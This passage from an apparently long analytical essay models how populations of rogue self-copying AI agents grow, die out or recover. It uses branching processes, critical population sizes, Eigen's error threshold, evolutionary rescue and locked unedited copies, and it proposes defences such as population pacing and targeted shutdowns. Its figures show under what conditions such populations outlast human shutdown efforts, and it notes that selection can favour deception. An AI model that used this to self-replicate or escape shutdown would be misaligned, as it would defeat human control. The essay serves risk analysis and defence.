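Losses per instance could also fall as the population grew if defenders had limited capacity. Suppose a team can shut down at most 100 instances a day, and the population would otherwise grow by 25% a day. A population of 300 would gain 75 instances a day and lose 100, so it would shrink, while a population of 500 would gain 125 and keep growing. The critical size is 400, and this strong Allee effect doesn't require instances to collaborate. Automated shutdowns would avoid the problem because their number can rise with the population.

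### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI companies gradually increase the number of agents they run together, a policy they call population pacing. At each stage, the company would measure in a controlled environment how the chance of adding agents changes with group size, estimate the critical size and keep its deployments below it. It would repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, because more capable agents or better teamwork would lower the critical size. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) similarly derives warning indicators for AI from ecological models.

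There is a strong case for testing larger groups even if the model is wrong in its details. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once, but the multi-agent results it had published on security-related tasks covered groups of at most 16. Tests with 100 or 1,000 agents could show whether collaboration helps with copying, and whether one success makes copying possible for every instance. If agents in a sealed network added members faster than realistic defences removed them, OpenAI would know that a group of that size was dangerous.

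Tests in which the population shrank would be less informative. In the example, groups of 16, 50, 100 and 400 would all shrink. Researchers would have to estimate the critical size by extrapolating beyond the tested sizes, and small errors would change the estimate greatly. If the true success rate of 16 agents were 8% instead of 10%, the critical size would be about 870, and if it were 12%, about 240. Measuring the rate to within two percentage points would take roughly 900 test runs of 16 agents each.

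The loss rate depends on how hard people outside the laboratory look for rogue agents, so laboratory tests can't settle it. In the example, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 80 if they removed 15% of instances per round instead of 20%, and rise to about 2,900 if they removed 25%. Even a company that tested its agents perfectly could therefore set a limit that became unsafe when defenders searched less.

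A company's limit would also not bind anyone else. People who download an open-weight model can run as many copies together as they can afford, so the developer would have to estimate the critical size before publishing the weights, and the estimate would have to cover groups much larger than any it planned to run itself.

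## When copies differ from their parents

A population of AI instances can last even if no kind of instance replaces itself, as long as the different kinds make enough copies of one another. A shrinking population can also recover if one of its last copies happens to be better than its parent. But most copies that differ from their parents are no better, and many don't work at all.

### Two kinds of machine

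Suppose some instances run on machines powerful enough to hold the model, while others run on weaker machines and use a model hosted elsewhere, as BobClaw does. The table gives the average number of copies an instance of each kind makes in its lifetime.

| Parent runs on | Copies on strong machines | Copies on weak machines |
|---|---|---|
| Strong machine | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weak machine | 0.15 | 0.4 |

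A population confined to strong machines would halve in each generation, and one confined to weak machines would shrink by 60%, but a population that uses both grows. An instance on a strong machine makes, on average, 0.5 copies on other strong machines and 3 on weak ones. Each copy on a weak machine starts a line that averages 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 instances, before it leaves the weak machines or ends. The 3 copies therefore lead to 5 instances on weak machines, which make 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 copies on strong ones. In total, each strong-machine instance leads to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 new instances on strong machines.

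Mathematicians call the table a mean matrix and get the growth rate from it directly. After enough generations the mix of types settles down, and each generation is then the same multiple, x, of the one before. For two types, x is the larger solution of

(0.5 − x)(0.4 − x) = 3 × 0.15,

which is about 1.12. This number is the matrix's leading eigenvalue, and according to *Viral Evolution and Adaptation as a Multivariate Branching Process* (2011) it plays the same role as m does when there is only one type. The population can last if it is above 1. (It is lower than 1.25 because a line may take several generations to get back to a strong machine.)

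Once the mix settles, about 19% of instances are on strong machines. A short test that starts with one instance on a weak machine could easily be misleading, because the expected population would fall from 1 to 0.55 in the first generation and would not get back above 1 until the fifth.

The extinction probability also depends on where the founder runs. Each type now has its own equation, and the true probabilities are again the smallest solution (*Extinction probabilities of branching processes with countably infinitely many types*, 2012). If the numbers of copies follow Poisson distributions, a founder on a strong machine has a 32% chance of starting a lasting line, compared with about 7% for a founder on a weak machine.

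Defenders who stopped copies at random would have to stop 11% of them to bring the population down to the threshold. If they instead targeted copies going from weak machines to strong ones, they would have to stop a third of those, or about 4% of all copies.

The eigenvalue rule needs care when instances of one type can never have descendants of another. If instances on weak machines made no copies on strong ones, the population would die out, even though each strong-machine instance would still make 3.5 copies on average. The earlier case of Claude installing a Qwen model is similar, because none of the later copies produces a Claude instance.

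### Copies that don't work

Faulty copies are an extreme case of a second type, one with no offspring. If an instance makes m copies on average and only a fraction f of them can copy themselves, its true mean offspring number is

f × m.

An agent with m = 1.25 needs more than 80% of its copies to work for its line to grow on average, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. With m = 1.1 it needs more than about 91%, and with m = 5 only more than 20%. A fault rate low enough to allow growth still makes a single founder's line less likely to survive. In the birth-death model, if one copy in ten is faulty, the 5% agent's chance falls from 20% to 11%.

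This correction matters when researchers count every running copy as a birth. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded about a third as often under the stricter test as under the ordinary one. If the two sets of runs were otherwise alike, only about a third of its running copies met the stricter standard, so an m based on running copies would have to exceed about 3 for the population to grow on average. The stricter test produced only two successes, too few for a reliable estimate.

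### Eigen's error threshold

Biologists have studied faulty copying since 1971, when Manfred Eigen asked how much information a molecule such as RNA could pass on if it copied itself imperfectly. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* describes his error threshold as a limit on how much a genome can store at a given mutation rate. If each of L letters has a chance e of being wrong, a copy is perfect with chance (1 − e)ᴸ. In the simplest version, a sequence that reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants can hold its place only if

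σ × (1 − e)ᴸ > 1.

So a longer genome needs more accurate copying.

Crossing this threshold doesn't necessarily kill the population. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, calculate each type's replacement rate by multiplying its number of offspring by the fraction without mutations. In one example, the better type has three offspring to the poorer type's two but mutates twice as often. When the poorer type's mutation rate passes 25%, its replacement rate exceeds the better type's and it takes over. The population dies out only when that mutation rate passes 50%, because then neither type can replace itself. The 80% rule for faulty copies is also an extinction threshold. But an AI population could cross an error threshold too, if a capable agent that is hard to set up lost out to a simpler one that nearly always works.

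Computers avoid Eigen's original problem because they can check a copy against the original and resend any part that differs. Without checks, and if a single wrong bit were fatal, an agent with m = 1.25 and 119 gigabytes of weights could tolerate only about two wrong bits in every ten trillion copied.

But exact files don't guarantee a working copy. Guan and colleagues required their agents to transfer the code, install the other software it needs and launch an independent replica, and any of these steps can fail on an unfamiliar machine. A configuration file can be a perfect copy and still contain the address of the parent's server. Eigen's formula applies here with setup steps in place of letters. If each step works 98% of the time and one failure ruins the copy, an agent with m = 1.25 produces an average of just above 1 working copy with 11 steps and just below 1 with 12.

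Most setup faults affect only the copy that has them, and the parent can try again with its original files. A bad edit to those files is worse because every later copy inherits it. Viruses also pass on harmful mutations, and some can evolve to tolerate more of them. *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* (O'Dea, Keller and Wilke, 2010) found that this tolerance is unlikely to greatly increase the mutation rate needed to make extinction certain.

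### Evolutionary rescue

Occasionally a copy is better than its parent. Before the others die out, a shrinking population may produce a variant that can sustain itself, as when a few bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue.

The chance of rescue depends on how many copies the doomed population makes before it disappears. If it starts with N instances and m is below 1, it makes Nm copies in the first generation, Nm² in the second, and so on. The total is

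N(m + m² + m³ + …) = Nm/(1 − m).

Let u be the chance that a copy is improved, meaning that its own m is above 1. The population then produces about Nu × m/(1 − m) improved copies. Each starts a lasting line with chance π, so the average number of lasting lines is Nuπ × m/(1 − m). If these successes are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives zero with a chance of e to the power of minus the average. The chance of at least one is therefore

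1 − exp(−Nuπ × m/(1 − m)).

Wahl and Campos (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, derive the same formula, except that they combine the chance that a mutation helps with the chance that its line survives.

A population of 100 instances with m = 0.9 makes about 900 copies before it dies out. If one copy in a thousand is improved, with m = 1.25 and therefore π = 0.2, then on average 0.9 of those copies are improved and 0.18 start a lasting line, so the chance of rescue is about 16%. Starting with 1,000 instances would raise that chance to 83%. Starting with 100 instances and m = 0.5 would give only a 2% chance, because the population would make just 100 copies. Defenders who speed up a population's decline therefore give it fewer chances to adapt.

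The formula's estimate is too high when m is very close to 1. At m = 0.99 it gives 86%, but an exact calculation for the birth-death model gives about 62%. A few lucky lines then produce most of the copies, so improved copies tend to appear together in the same lines.

If people keep restarting the population, rescue will eventually happen. In the earlier example, two releases a day kept about 20 instances running, and those instances made 18 copies a day. With the same u and π, one of these copies would start a self-sustaining line after about nine months on average.

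All this assumes that an improvement exists. Wahl and Campos show that rescue is always less likely when only a limited set of mutations is available, and that even a very high mutation rate can't then guarantee it. In one group of simulations, each with ten possible mutations drawn at random, the average chance of rescue was about 36%, but many of the draws included no helpful mutation. Similarly, an AI population might need one particular thing that none of its members can find, such as a new way to pay for servers.

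### Do agents improve their copies?

The hardest number to estimate is u. Agents don't have to wait for random mutations, since they can read their own code, work out what went wrong and revise the instructions they leave for their copies. But these changes may not help.

The best data come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite agents' code and an archive keeps the working versions as possible parents. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed its public logs. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts produced a working agent on one set of software problems, and 75% did on another. A typical edit on the first set fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

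The edits also didn't seem to fix the failures they targeted. Each edit began with one randomly chosen failure, and in 145 cases where He could check, the new agent succeeded at the failed task 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

The best agent's score still rose from 20% to 50%. A simulation that made edits neutral on average, but kept the archive's rules for choosing parents, produced a median best score of 51%. In runs where each working agent replaced the last, the best score was only 23%. So selection among many variants could account for the whole improvement. A bad version wastes only one test in an archive, but in a self-copying population it may waste a server and the money its parent gave it.

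Written advice has a mixed record too. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own instructions for a task before attempting it. Their success rate fell by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with no instructions, while instructions from human experts raised it by 18 to 25 points. Some agents never found the advice they had written, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from files describing a software project, because the agents mostly failed for lack of skill rather than information.

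Other results are more encouraging. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agent-written instructions helped, though less than human-written ones. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, notes from earlier attempts were also associated with higher success. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific discovery that revises its own setup. It reports seven runs in which the original setup made no progress and every gain came after a revision.

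The difference may be whether there is an obvious fault to fix. The seven *Organon* runs began with systematic failures, such as workers that lacked information about what form their output should take. In controlled tests on a small model, He found a similar pattern. Edits raised the model's score by 5 points on average when its instructions contained planted mistakes, but lowered it by 19 points when they contained none, largely because the model rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of its answers. In a second study, He prevented the editor from changing that line, and edits to instructions without planted mistakes then did little harm.

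A self-copying agent that keeps failing at the same step might find a useful fix, and every later copy could inherit it. Changes are riskier for an agent that already works fairly well. They may also do more harm to copying than to answering questions, because one broken step can ruin the whole attempt to copy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes programs that build and train small models, which then write out the program for the next generation. Selection made them better at copying themselves, but most mutations were lethal. When the weights themselves mutated, populations either collapsed or stopped mutating.

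### How much change is too much?

If half of all edits break a copy, an agent that edits every copy needs an m above 2 to replace itself. An agent with m = 1.25 can edit at most 40% of its copies and still replace itself. An improved variant that keeps editing its copies faces the same limit, because they will break just as often.

The next table returns to the 100 instances with m = 0.9. In it, 50% of edits break the copy, 5% raise its m to 1.25, and the rest make no difference. The 50% is close to He's figure for software problems, but the 5% is a guess.

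| Share of copies edited | Working copies per improved instance | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.24 | 15% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 38% |
| 20% | 1.13 | 39% |
| 30% | 1.06 | 27% |
| 40% or more | 1 or fewer | none |

Some editing helps this population a great deal, but too much removes any chance of rescue. Testing each change first, as Qu and colleagues propose, would make editing safer, because a bad edit would then waste a little time instead of ruining a copy. In He's tests, discarding edits that lowered the score on a separate set of questions reduced the damage for one model by a third to a half. But an agent can't easily test whether a change will help its descendants survive for a month.

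### Locked copies

The simplest protection is to leave some copies unedited. Harris (2026) proves in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that this can be powerful. In the model, each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. Harris calls a program's growth factor its fitness and assumes that humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power the program's descendants get.

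A program's own fitness matters less than its lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of all its descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1.2 and designs successors just as good as itself. The second program's line is larger by the fourth generation, and the gap keeps growing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes earlier work that applied a similar idea, using the performance of an agent's descendants to guide which agents to develop further.

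Harris also proves that fitness need not rise over time. The basic model allows every program to design a slightly worse successor, in which case fitness can fall to zero.

Suppose every program has at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest value that any line can reach. For any level below that maximum, some program eventually exceeds it and leaves a locked line. That line grows faster than all the programs that stay below the level, so its share of the population approaches 100%. Without an upper limit, the result fails, and a large share of the population can have very low fitness at any time.

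Software can easily make locked copies by copying its files and never editing them. But the theorem covers only shares of an expected population, not whether a real population will survive. If the highest reachable fitness is below 1, the population dies out even as its average fitness rises. Chance can also end a line whose expected numbers are growing. Suppose a founder with m = 1.25 locks one copy in ten and ruins the other nine with bad edits. The expected number of locked copies grows by 25% per generation, in line with the theorem, but the founder's line has only about a 2% chance of lasting, compared with 20% if it had edited nothing.

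The model also leaves out programs communicating, merging their code or responding to what other programs or people do. Harris is mainly concerned with AI development under human control. If people reward programs that seem useful, and deception helps a program seem useful, selection can increase both real usefulness and deception. Harris therefore suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgement. In a rogue population, humans would have much less control over which programs spread.

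A program's fitness is also constant in the model, but a real locked copy could stop working if a hosting company changed its rules. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies populations whose conditions change. In its basic model, each instance makes one of two choices, and only those that choose correctly for that generation have offspring. Suppose the first choice is right in 70% of generations, the second is right in the rest, and each correct instance makes three copies. A line that always makes the first choice dies out the first time that choice is wrong. If 70% of the line's instances make the first choice and 30% make the second, the line grows by about 63% per generation in the long run, which is the best any fixed split can do. So copies that differ from their parents can help a line survive even if none of them is an improvement.

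Lo and Zhao also compare ways of adapting after conditions change. Natural selection alone can be very slow if the right behaviour starts out rare. Lines adapt faster if members pass on what they learn, and faster still if they generate several variants and keep the best, provided they learn well enough. But if members judge variants by the wrong standard, generating more of them only moves the line towards the wrong behaviour sooner. For instance, an agent that kept whichever version earned the most money might discard the caution that had kept its ancestors running. Natural selection can eventually correct this mistake in Lo and Zhao's model, but a small population might die out first.
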